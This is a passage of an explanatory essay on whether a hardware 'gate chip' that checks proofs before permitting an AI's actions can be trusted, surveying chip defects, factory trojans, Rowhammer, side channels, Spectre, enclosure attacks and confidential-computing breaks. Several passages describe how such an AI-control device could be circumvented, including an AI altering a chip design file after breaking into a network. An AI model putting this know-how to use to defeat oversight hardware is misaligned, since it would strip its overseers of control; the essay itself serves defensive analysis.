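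A defective chip keeps making mistakes. The median one in Google's tests gave about one wrong output every 51 days of checking (820,000 per billion hours). Many defective chips fail only at a certain voltage or temperature, or with certain data, which makes them hard to catch. Trying every pair of 64-bit inputs to a single instruction would take 2^128 tests, or about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. For one widely deployed type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. When Google sent suspicious chips back to their makers, the makers couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of cases.

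The newest detailed study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's AI training clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such GPUs. To find them, the team had to replay the training job that had gone wrong, using the same data. Some GPUs then gave a wrong result every time, others only once in 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear from heavy computation. Google's engineers also see chips go bad in use, but they blame latent manufacturing defects because the faults usually appear too early for ordinary ageing. On either explanation, a gate chip that passes every test on delivery may give wrong results a year later.

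If someone built 10,000 gate chips at these rates, about ten would silently miscompute. Most of their mistakes would be useless to an attacker, but even an attacker who could only submit proofs might be able to exploit a bad chip. It could send valid proofs, which arouse no suspicion, and use any wrong rejections as clues to the defect. Unlike the Pentium bug, though, such a defect is specific to one chip, so the attacker can't study it on another copy and has to do all its searching where the owners can watch.

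### Changes made in the factory

Most companies that design chips send their designs to another company's factory. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) examines what a dishonest factory could do to a design that was perfect when it arrived. Anyone who sends out a fully verified processor design faces this risk.

Researchers added a circuit about as large as a single logic gate to an open-source processor and had the chip made. The circuit contains a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge. A little charge flows in each time a certain wire switches, and it leaks away when the wire is quiet. Ordinary programs rarely switch this wire, but an attacker can write a program that switches it fast enough to fill the capacitor. The circuit then changes the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the machine.

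The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. None of the five standard benchmark programs triggered it. The added circuitry took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, and its power use was far smaller than the normal fluctuations in the processor's power use. Simulating the digital design can't reveal the attack, because the simulation treats each wire as either 0 or 1 and doesn't model the accumulation of charge.

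On a gate chip, the attacker would have to influence manufacture and later get a triggering program accepted. The second step would be easy, because the program only needs to execute ordinary permitted instructions in an unusual rhythm. It can therefore satisfy S and come with a valid proof. In the model, the program never gains full control of the machine.

An even less visible change adds no circuitry. Factories give each region of a transistor its electrical character by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) proposed altering the dopants in a few existing transistors so that their outputs stay fixed, while all the wires and gates remain where the drawing puts them. Their paper, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, first published in 2013, applied this method to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge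 processors. The altered generator's output looked random and passed the usual statistical tests, but someone who knew the fixed values had only about 2^32 possibilities to try instead of 2^128, which would take about four seconds at a billion tries a second.

Yang and colleagues point out that investigators can find dopant changes by taking a chip apart layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope, although this is laborious. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* therefore overstated the case. Yang and colleagues also note that dopant changes leave little room for a trigger, so the altered part misbehaves all the time. That makes them a poor way to attack the proof check itself, because if a stuck transistor made the chip accept everything, the owners would notice the first time they submitted a bad proof. Submitting bad proofs wouldn't reveal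 a weak random number generator, which matters for any gate chip that makes its own keys.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the owners can inspect what they receive, using four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One group introduced ten differences per chip between the design file and the silicon by adding or replacing logic cells. The other group ground the chips down from the back, photographed the lowest layer and had software compare every cell with the design.

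| Feature size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Altogether they found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells. All three changes they missed replaced one cell with another. They found every added cell, including those where the design had only filler, which is where a circuit like A2 would sit.

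This is encouraging for a gate chip, which could be small and use an older process. Yang's whole processor measured 2.1 square millimetres at 65 nanometres, so imaging it at the same rate would take about 26 hours. A chip of 100 square millimetres at 28 nanometres would take about five months to image on one microscope and would produce about 37,000 false alarms.

But the test was easier than a real inspection would be. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the design files. They also placed the changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the kind of change that inspectors tend to miss. Changing the dopants, for example, would barely alter the visible cell structure that the software compared.

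Inspection also destroys the chip, so the owners can examine only a sample and must trust the rest. A factory prints its chips from a common set of masks, and if the change is in the masks, inspecting one chip is enough to find it. If the factory uses altered masks for only some of the chips, the chance of finding a bad one depends on how many there are. Suppose a tenth of the chips are bad and the owners destroy 30 at random. The probability that they miss all the bad ones is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If one chip in a thousand is bad, that probability rises to about 97%.

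The comparison also depends on an unaltered design file. Yang and colleagues think their attack is easier to carry out one step before the factory, when engineers place and connect the cells. At that stage the design is a computer file, so an AI that broke into the right network could alter it without bribing anyone. The finished chip would then match the altered file, and the comparison would miss the change. To catch it, the owners would have to extract the circuit from the final layout and compare it with the one in the proof, which software can do.

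### One flipped bit and a checked program

Even if the design is correct and the manufacturer is honest, the chip still has to hold its data unchanged while it works. In 2003, Andrew Appel, who published his minimal proof checker that year, and his student Sudhakar Govindavajhala tested what happens to a checked program when the chip fails to do this.

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, studied Java, which relies on a check before a program runs, much as a gate chip does. Each value in Java has a type, which determines what the program may do with it. The system checks that the program never uses a value as the wrong type. A program that passes can't reach memory that doesn't belong to it, so the system can run it alongside trusted code with no further barrier. Researchers had proved that this works, but their proofs assume that the computer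 "faithfully executes its specified instruction set", as Govindavajhala and Appel put it, and a memory error breaks that assumption.

Their program passes the check honestly. It creates one record of type A and hundreds of thousands of type B, and fills nearly all their fields with the address of the single A record. Then it rereads the fields until one of them changes:

1. A flipped bit in an address shifts it by a power of two, so it now points somewhere else in memory.
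2. Because almost all of memory has the same contents, the place it points to almost certainly holds the address of the A record.
3. The program reads that address from a field that should, according to its type, point to a B record.
4. The program now has two names of different types for the same record. It can store a number under one name and use it as an address under the other, which lets it read or write anything.

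On IBM's version of Java, 26 of the 32 bits in each address were usable in this way, and about 70% of single-bit flips in the program's memory would give it complete control. In another test, they flipped random bits anywhere in the memory of a smaller machine. The program took over in 998 of 3,032 trials, and crashes were rare enough that it had a 71% chance of succeeding before one happened. A more cautious version of the program raised this to 94%. They also caused real errors by warming the memory chips with a lamp, and in about 15 trials the success rate was close to the predicted 71%.

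An earlier study had found that a random memory error in the code of SSH would compromise its security about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker chose the program, the same kind of error was, on a rough comparison, hundreds of times more likely to compromise security. This result is experimental support for the critics' strong claim. The risk rose because the attacker had designed the program so that almost any memory error would compromise security, not because the memory had become less reliable.

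Govindavajhala and Appel say that their technique also applies to proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee had proposed such code as a way to avoid run-time checks, but a gate chip that omitted those checks would have nothing to stop a program whose addresses had changed. The chip should therefore keep a hardware barrier around each program's memory, even though the proof makes it redundant in theory. The barrier would stop most stray memory accesses, unless a bit flip occurred in the barrier's own settings.

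In 2003, an attacker who could only run programs had to wait for a cosmic ray to cause a memory error, which took months on a typical computer, or spread the program to many machines. An attacker with physical access to the device could heat it to cause errors.

### Rowhammer

Attackers no longer had to wait once researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described Rowhammer, the attack that Omohundro cites, in 2014. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as charge in a microscopic capacitor, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory rewrites every row many times a second. Accessing one row heavily can drain cells in neighbouring rows before the next rewrite. The researchers flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including modules from all three large manufacturers. According to Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, this lets an attacker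 with few privileges change memory that it has no permission to touch.

In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien used Rowhammer against Native Client, a Google system for running machine code from websites inside the Chrome browser. Before running any code, Native Client used a validator to check that it contained only allowed instructions and jumped only to places the validator had also checked. Seaborn and Dullien submitted code that passed, then had it access memory repeatedly until bits flipped in the approved code itself. The right flip turned a safe jump into an unsafe one, which let the program escape Native Client. The program could read its own code, so it could check whether a flip was useful and keep going if not.

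Of the published attacks, this one most resembles an attack on a gate chip. The validator's verdict was correct for the code it had read. Chrome also protected that code against overwriting, as a gate chip would protect its copy of P, but the protection applied to write instructions, and this program never wrote to its code. The attacker needed no equipment or accomplice, only the ability to run an accepted program.

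Google responded by changing the rule so that the validator rejected an instruction the attack had used to make its accesses reach the memory chips. A few months later, other researchers caused bit flips from JavaScript, which doesn't have that instruction. A gate chip's owners could have the same problem if they tried to address Rowhammer in S, because a rule against known access patterns would still permit unknown ones.

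Memory manufacturers added circuits that monitor for suspicious access and refresh the threatened rows. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere found access patterns that got past these circuits on all 40 of the then-current DDR4 modules they tested. Its successor, DDR5, was supposed to be better protected and has some on-chip error correction. In September 2025 the Zurich group and Google announced Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. On an ordinary computer, it gave an unprivileged program full control of the machine in as little as 109 seconds.

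GPU memory is vulnerable too. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, which flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000. A single flip in a stored image-recognition model reduced the model's accuracy from 80% to almost nothing. In 2026, attacks named GDDRHammer and GPUBreach corrupted the tables that determine which program may use which part of a GPU's memory, and from there took over the computer the GPU was attached to.

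All these attackers ran their own code. An attacker who can only submit proofs has less control, but can still influence which addresses the checker reads, since a proof can refer to the same earlier lines repeatedly. In 2018 researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam flipped bits in a server's memory just by sending it traffic over a fast network. Flipping bits by submitting a proof would be harder, because processors keep recently used data in a cache and seldom reread it from main memory, but the theorem about the checker doesn't rule out such an attack.

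The simplest remedy for a gate chip is to use static memory instead, as processors do for their caches. Static memory holds each bit in a small loop of transistors that continually reinforces its value, and Rowhammer doesn't work on it. It takes more space and is more vulnerable to cosmic rays, but a chip that runs short programs could fit everything it needs in it. This supports Omohundro's argument that engineers can design a system to be safe without having to defend an arbitrary one. But such a design protects only against disturbances that engineers already know about, and the industry sold vulnerable memory for about four years before the 2014 paper.

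### Defences and what they assume

No single defence covers all these attacks, because they need different access and exploit different assumptions.

| Way the chip departs from its model | Access level needed | Main defence | What the defence assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design error | Submit proofs if the checker uses the faulty circuit; otherwise run accepted programs | Proof of the design | The proof covers the faulty part |
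| Defective part | Submit proofs or run accepted programs | Two chips that must agree | They don't make the same mistake on the same input |
| Hidden circuit such as A2 | Influence manufacture, then run accepted programs | Imaging a sample; a second supplier | The sample is typical and the design file honest; the suppliers are not both corrupt |
| Altered dopants | Influence manufacture | Functional tests and closer microscopy | The change shows up in one of them |
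| Memory errors from heat | Run accepted programs and stand beside the device | Error correction, with shutdown after repeated errors | Few bits flip in any one word |
| Rowhammer | Run accepted programs | Static memory; error correction | Nothing else disturbs the cells; few bits flip in any one word |

Error correction adds redundant bits to stored data. The usual scheme stores 64 bits as a 72-bit word, and any two valid words differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the stored word is still closest to the original, and the circuit restores it. If two flip, the word lies midway between valid ones, and the circuit reports an error it cannot correct. If three flip, the word may be one place away from a different valid word, in which case the circuit changes it to that word and reports the error as corrected.

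Govindavajhala and Appel recommended error correction because three accidental flips in one word are extremely unlikely, but they warned that its designers had natural faults in mind, not a coordinated attack. In 2018 the Amsterdam group showed that Rowhammer could produce triple flips in error-corrected server memory. Govindavajhala and Appel also advised shutting the machine down after a burst of corrected errors. This would stop many such attempts, because an attacker searching for three flips usually causes single ones first.

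For a stronger check, a gate chip could compute a one-time authentication tag when it loads a program, like the tags its owners could use for updates, and verify the tag before it uses each part of the program. As long as the numbers used to compute the tag stayed secret, the check would almost certainly detect any number of bit flips. Intel's SGX, which protects confidential programs, has used a similar check on memory. In 2017 researchers triggered this check with Rowhammer, and the processor locked up until someone restarted it.

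Neither method helps if the processor calculates a wrong value and then stores it, because the redundant bits will protect the wrong value. The faults in ByteDance's GPUs were of this type, and error correction missed them. Such faults also often don't produce the single-bit flips that error-correcting codes handle best. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a GPU's logic that took more than three million hours of computing. Only a minority of the corrupted results that differed from the correct ones by flipped bits had a single flip.

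The remedy for faulty logic is to do each calculation twice. Repeating it on the same chip catches more errors than one might expect, according to Mitra and colleagues, because the chip's internal state has usually changed in the meantime and the error comes out differently. But the core that could decrypt its own faulty encryption shows why this check shouldn't be relied on. Repeating the calculation on a second chip is safer. If one chip in a thousand is defective and the defects are independent, both chips are defective in one pair out of a million, and even those two would have to accept the same false proof for the error to go unnoticed. Google's engineers reject full duplication because it more than doubles the area and energy of the circuits concerned. That rules it out for a data centre but matters little for a gate chip, which might do much less computing than the AI it controls.

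Two identical chips share their design errors and any backdoor in the masks. The owners could therefore buy chips with different designs from different factories and require both to accept every proof. They could also run each program on both chips and stop at the first difference in output. A backdoor in only one chip could then stop the machine but not make it misbehave. This assumes that the suppliers are separate, since an attacker who corrupts something they share could corrupt both chips. Their separation is difficult to establish because competing companies license the same circuits, use the same few design programs and often send their designs to the same factory.

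The device also needs a part that combines the two chips' verdicts and permits the action only if they agree. This part can be simple enough to build from a few relays, or from transistors large enough to inspect under an ordinary microscope. It needs no software, and an attacker who only sends files could hardly influence it except through the two chips, but someone with physical access to the device could bypass it with a piece of wire.

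## Whether the device keeps its secrets when watched or opened

An attacker who steals a signing key can get past a gate chip without forging a proof or breaking a cipher. The owners' update key would let the attacker replace S with a rule that permits anything on every chip that trusts that key. An attestation key extracted from a chip would let the attacker pass off an ordinary computer as that chip, so an inspector would wrongly believe that the computer was checking proofs.

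Security reductions such as the one for Lamport's signatures assume that the attacker sees only messages and signatures. A real device also takes time and draws current while it signs, and someone may be able to open it.

### Timing and power

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out a private key from how long a device takes to use it. To sign with RSA, a device raises a number to a secret power. A simple program does this by squaring a running result for each bit of the secret exponent and doing an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. Multiplications take slightly different times for different numbers, so an attacker who knows the messages can guess a bit, calculate which messages should take longer if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with the measured times. If the guess is wrong, the prediction won't match the measurements. The attacker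 can then recover a 2048-bit exponent with roughly 2,048 such decisions instead of up to 2^2048 guesses at the whole exponent.

In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to recover secret keys by measuring a chip's electric current, which depends slightly on the data the chip is processing. Someone who attacks AES-128 this way can guess the key one byte at a time, because some values early in the calculation depend on only one key byte. The key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, which makes 4,096 guesses, compared with 2^128 for guessing the whole key at once.

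The signal is usually much weaker than the noise, but averaging brings it out. Suppose the current differs by 1 unit depending on whether some bit is 0 or 1, while everything else on the chip makes each measurement vary with a standard deviation of 100 units. The attacker sorts n measurements into two equal groups by the guessed value of the bit. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

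> 2 × 100 / √n

Averaging a million measurements reduces the random error to 0.2 units, so a real difference of 1 unit stands out. Adding noise helps the defender, but an attacker can offset ten times as much noise by taking a hundred times as many measurements.

An attacker may be able to measure timing without the physical access needed to measure current. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted an RSA key from a server over a local network in about two hours. Careful programmers now write constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the key is. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 showed that these steps can still take different amounts of time, because modern processors slow their clocks when they draw too much power, and the power they draw depends on the data. The attack remotely extracted keys from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, weeks before Castryck and Decru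 broke the scheme itself.

A gate chip could avoid much of this by using a fixed-speed clock and Lamport's signatures. If the chip has stored the matching public values in advance, the only secret numbers it reads when signing are those it is about to publish anyway. Each key signs only once, so an attacker can't average measurements over many signatures. The chip handles every secret number when it generates them, so the owners should have it generate them before it leaves their possession.

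### Spectre and Meltdown

Until 2018, people proving properties of software could reasonably assume that a processor's internal shortcuts affected only its speed. In January of that year, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use these shortcuts to read secret data. Together they affected most computers then in use.

Main memory is slow, so when a program reaches a test whose outcome depends on data that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. The discarded instructions leave no trace in the state that the instruction set defines, but they may have moved data into the cache, and a program can find out what the cache holds by timing its own memory accesses.

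A Spectre attack can target a program that reads entry i of a table only if i lies within the table. The attacker first trains the processor to predict that the test will succeed, then supplies an i that is too large. The processor reads a secret beyond the end of the table and fetches another piece of memory whose address depends on that secret. It then detects the misprediction and undoes everything except the change to the cache. The cruder Meltdown attack let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors of the time, because the processor briefly used the data before blocking access to it.

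The program with the table could have come with a valid proof that it never reads outside the table, and the secret would still leak, because the proof covers the abstract machine and not the physical processor. In *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, the Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026) doubted that a formally proved kernel would end security bugs, because such proofs had given no protection once processors turned out to differ from everyone's models of them.

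Manufacturers have repeatedly patched these flaws, and researchers have kept finding similar ones. *SKYFALL* describes a recent one in AMD processors. To find cached data quickly, the processor guesses its location from a short hash of the address, but different addresses can have the same hash. Privileged software can use these collisions to read data left behind by a virtual machine that the processor is supposed to protect from it. AMD had already issued defences against an earlier attack on this mechanism, but the new attack exploits gaps in them.

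A gate chip doesn't need to be fast, so its designers can choose a simple processor without speculative execution. That rules out Spectre attacks, but programs can still affect each other's timing through a shared cache.

### What the seL4 proofs say about time

The proof that the seL4 kernel keeps one program's secrets from another assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. seL4's developers write in their list of assumptions, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers messages that one program might leave for another in the kernel's memory, but not timing, because the verification has no concept of time (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019). The proofs that the kernel works correctly and that one program can't alter another's data don't depend on this assumption about channels.

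Since 2018, researchers associated with seL4 have tried to close the gap with a technique called time protection. Suppose a program T holds a secret and tries to signal it to a spy program S. T can fill the cache with its own data or leave it alone, and S can then time its own memory accesses to tell which. To prevent this, the kernel has to divide or reset every part of the processor that T and S share. It can divide a large cache into separate regions for T and S. It can't divide smaller parts inside each processor core, so it has to reset them whenever it switches from T to S. How long the reset takes depends on what T did, so the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting S.

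Ordinary processors don't let the kernel do all this. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm chips the group tested had no instruction for resetting some of these parts, and some parts couldn't be switched off either, so the kernel couldn't close certain timing channels. The group therefore asked for a new contract between hardware and software, in which the manufacturer promises that the kernel can divide or reset everything that affects timing.

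Processors can meet the contract with little loss of performance. Researchers at ETH Zurich added a reset instruction to a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted the idea to a larger core that reorders its instructions for speed, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

The proof is taking longer. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* defines time protection precisely and gives a machine-checked proof of it for a simplified model of an operating system. Extending this to seL4 itself means recording every memory address that the kernel touches, since even reading an address can change the cache. In September 2026, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* reported that this had broken at least 685 steps in the existing proofs, many of which relied on nothing changing at that point. The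 group has been working on other ways to track the addresses. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, adds that the work had stopped for lack of money until a German government agency revived it in January 2025.

Letting programs communicate can also open a channel for leaks. Copying data from one program's memory to the other's closes the channel but adds 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. On processors without a suitable reset instruction, the kernel can try to push old data out of the cache by loading new data. According to Sison's September talk, this method still leaks, and proving it effective would require knowing the exact rule by which the cache discards data.

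When the proof is finished, it will replace the false assumption that there are no timing channels with the much narrower assumption that the reset instruction resets everything it should. The company PlanV plans to verify the circuit for that instruction as well. Neither effort covers the current the device draws or the radiation it emits, which an attacker can measure from outside.

A gate chip could get most of the benefit today by running one program at a time and clearing the whole processor between programs. The accepted program could still signal by timing its answers, so the chip should release answers only at fixed times.

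### Attacks on confidential computing

A cloud customer may want to process data without letting the company running the server read it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips for this purpose under the name confidential computing. The processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory, keeps even the operating system out of it, and signs an attestation identifying the program it started. A gate chip that proved its identity remotely would work in much the same way.

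In the autumn of 2025, academic groups announced three attacks that each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gave the attacker access to data protected by Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the interposer cost $50 to build. WireTap, whose equipment cost under $1,000, extracted one of Intel's attestation keys just by recording the encrypted traffic. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

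*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the recording attack to DDR5, the current type of server memory. The attack works because server processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. Intel's signing program looks up entries in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the program read, and recovered the key from a single signature. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's system rated it as trusted.

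With that key they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer. They also got past Nvidia's checks by presenting an attestation from a different computer's GPU as their own, and then ran supposedly protected AI workloads with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which a dishonest server operator already has.

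In earlier work, the equipment for such an attack was estimated to cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Any security argument that relied on the earlier estimate was therefore off by a factor of at least 170.

Intel (2025) replied that such attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it didn't plan to list the problem as a vulnerability. It had stated in 2021 that this encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, if the attacker has physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack, as does AMD. The companies had published this assumption, but some customers bought the chips because they didn't trust whoever had the machine. In some blockchain networks, for example, anyone may join with a home computer if it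 presents a valid attestation.

DDRop, an interposer presented in September 2026, makes the memory module ignore selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is old. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the parts cost $159 and that someone can install the device in minutes. On Intel processors, they used it to make a backdoored virtual machine attest that it was a legitimate one. This forgery works even in the stronger memory-protection mode that Intel recommended in 2025 against Battering RAM.

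The theorem about Silver, the verified processor, assumes that memory never returns old data in this way, but an attacker can violate that assumption with $159 of parts.

Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, only control of the server's privileged software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a dishonest operator can redirect an AMD security processor's memory traffic to another device while the machine starts up. The start-up checks pass, but the protection is never set up, and the operator can then forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys. The chip uses a different key for each version of its firmware, so anyone with the seed can derive the key for a repaired version and falsely attest that the machine runs it.

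| Attack | Equipment | What the attacker gains | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 interposer | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD | Different addresses lead to different places in memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation key | Encrypted traffic reveals nothing useful |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys on AMD | Encrypted traffic reveals nothing useful |
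| DDRop (2026) | $159 interposer | Forged Intel attestation | Memory returns the last value stored |
| Mior (2026) | None | Forged AMD attestation | Traffic meant for memory goes to memory |
| AMD seed extraction (2026) | None | Seed of the attestation keys | Only approved code can read the chip's root secret |

Replacing the encryption requires new processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't change the encryption on existing ones with an update. Some customers now demand proof that a machine is in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) states that a guarded building makes these attacks harder, but relying on it means trusting its guards and technicians again.

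The weakness came from a choice that a gate chip's designers needn't repeat. Intel's earlier version for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and could detect replayed data, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up those protections to reach a terabyte. A gate chip that runs short programs could keep the stronger scheme, or keep all its memory on the chip, where an interposer can't be inserted between the processor and the memory.

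### Enclosures that erase their keys

An attacker who can't eavesdrop on the memory may still open the chip. The classic example of a device built to resist this is the IBM 4758, a plug-in card from the late 1990s that banks used to store their cryptographic keys. In 1998 it became the first device certified at the highest level of the American standard for cryptographic hardware.

IBM wrapped the card's electronics in a flexible sheet printed with fine conducting lines and set the package in resin. Drilling or cutting through the sheet breaks a line or changes its resistance. A battery powers the sensors and the memory that holds the keys, even in storage, and the card erases the keys at once if a sensor trips. The card also monitors voltage, temperature and radiation, because an attacker could use any of them to get around the erasure. Static memory keeps its contents for a while without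 power if it is cold enough, so an attacker could freeze the card, cut the power and read the keys. Strong X-rays can fix the contents in place. Data that stays in the same cells for years can also leave a lasting trace, so the card has to keep changing where and how it stores its keys.

Even at room temperature, turning off a chip doesn't always clear its memory. Researchers have recovered everything in the on-chip memory of three modern Arm processors by keeping that memory powered while the rest of the processor restarted. A gate chip that has detected an intrusion should therefore overwrite its keys rather than just switch off.

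The current standard, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019. Like NIST's 2009 draft, it requires a tamper-detecting envelope at level 4, its highest. Laboratories check the envelope and test whether the device shuts down or erases its keys outside its normal range of voltage and temperature. The maker must also protect the device against deliberately induced faults. But when the standard took effect, NIST had not defined any side-channel tests, so a level 4 certificate did not show that a device resisted Kocher's attacks. A certificate also doesn't indicate how much money or skill an attacker would need.

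Nobody seems to have published a successful attack through the 4758's enclosure, even though the device guarded a great deal of money. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge showed that a dishonest bank employee could extract its keys without touching the enclosure. The commands in IBM's banking software were each harmless, but someone with the right permissions could combine them to export a key in a weakened form. Breaking that form took about two days on a circuit board costing around $1,000. IBM changed the software. The hardware had met its specification, and the failure was in the top row of the gate chip's table.

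In 2019 two researchers at the French company Ledger took over another maker's security module by sending it malformed commands. They extracted its secrets, and a flaw in how it verified signatures let them install their own firmware, which survived an update. An attacker who could only submit files to a gate chip might try the same approach. But both flaws were in software, and a verified checker with a verified input reader is meant to exclude such flaws.

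Cheaper enclosures have done worse. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson found that two officially evaluated models of payment terminal left the wire carrying card data exposed to a simple tap. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had spent about six months with laboratory equipment getting through the protective mesh on an Infineon security chip and reading the data inside. He practised on other copies of the chip, which weakens any defence that relies on giving the attacker only one chance per device.

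### Tamper-resistant AI chips

Proposed tamper-resistant AI chips usually face a different attacker than a gate chip does. If a laboratory uses a gate chip to restrain its own AI, the people around the device are defenders unless the AI corrupts one of them. Most AI-chip proposals are meant to let a government or treaty partner check how the holder uses the chips. The potential attacker is then the holder, who can tamper with the chips in private for years.

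In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on each data-centre AI chip. They distinguished holders who mostly cooperate from those who would cheat in secret and those who would attack the chips openly, and argued that modest protection is useful against the milder cases. In 2025 James Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which an auxiliary processor checks how an AI chip is used and a tamper-responding enclosure surrounds both. The system is still a design, but they hope that rival governments could rely on it to verify agreements, which is far more than anyone has asked of a bank's security card.

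Heat and cabling make the enclosure harder to build. A card like the 4758 could draw at most 25 watts from its slot, and the resin could carry away that much heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and needs many fast connections to neighbouring chips. Every cooling pipe and cable needs an opening in the enclosure. A gate chip could be as small and cool as the 4758, so the existing kind of enclosure would work for it.

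An attacker's chance of extracting a key also depends on how many chips it has. Suppose that opening a chip to read its key works one time in a hundred and otherwise destroys the key. A thief with one bank card has a 1% chance. A government with 100,000 AI chips can sacrifice 1,000 and expect about ten successes. If all the chips shared a key, the government's chance of getting it would be over 99.99%. If each chip has its own key, the government gets about ten identities, each of which it can load onto any number of imitation chips unless inspectors notice the same identity appearing twice.

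On November 12, 2026, AMD announced chips with a second piece of silicon bonded over the back of the main one, where attackers often work with lasers and microscopes. According to the company's statement in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the extra layer detects attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes the layer. Refusing to start is also the right response to tampering for a gate chip without keys. The AMD chips can run AI models and support SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature standard that would suit a gate chip's updates. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so outsiders haven't yet had the chance to attack one.

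Limits on chips in private hands have a poor record. The Nvidia CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card, used the same chip as the A100, one of the company's AI products, but with most of the chip's abilities disabled. In September 2026, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a German hacker conference, presented a way to restore the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory. The people who unlocked the card weren't a government, although Nvidia hadn't built it to withstand one.

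### A chip with no secrets

A gate chip that only checks proofs and accepts signed updates needs no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by watching it or reading its memory. The attacker would have to change what the chip does by causing faults, replacing its public key or swapping the whole device.

The owners would still have to protect the private key for updates, but they could keep it away from the AI. They could store it in an offline security module in a vault, or require signatures from several people with separate keys. They could also make S permanent and have no update key, but then they could never correct a mistake in S.

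The main loss is that such a chip can't prove its identity remotely. An impostor can copy all its public contents and imitate it perfectly. Test proofs won't expose the impostor, because it can reject every bad proof the inspectors send and still accept one they would never think of. The chip also can't receive confidential programs or use the one-time authentication that needs no hardness assumption.

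If the chip holds no secret key, its owners must make sure that the device on the cable is theirs by keeping it in a locked room, sealing it and inspecting it in person. This takes little effort for a laboratory that runs its own AI in its own building, and a chip without secrets is the better choice there. Two governments that want to check on each other's data centres can use such a chip only if each lets the other's inspectors stay in the room. Otherwise they need a chip that contains a key, and the party with the most reason to extract the key will have possession of the chip.

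## Whether physical assumptions can be turned into theorems

Tegmark and Omohundro would counter attacks on real chips by including more physics in the proof. Engineers would use a model of the memory's electrical behaviour to prove that it holds its values, rather than assuming that it does. Nobody has done this for a whole chip, but cryptographers have been proving theorems about hardware that leaks information or has been tampered with since 2003, and John von Neumann lectured on unreliable parts in 1952. All these theorems still rest on a physical assumption, so they help only if that assumption is safer than the one it replaces.

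### Putting the physics into the proof

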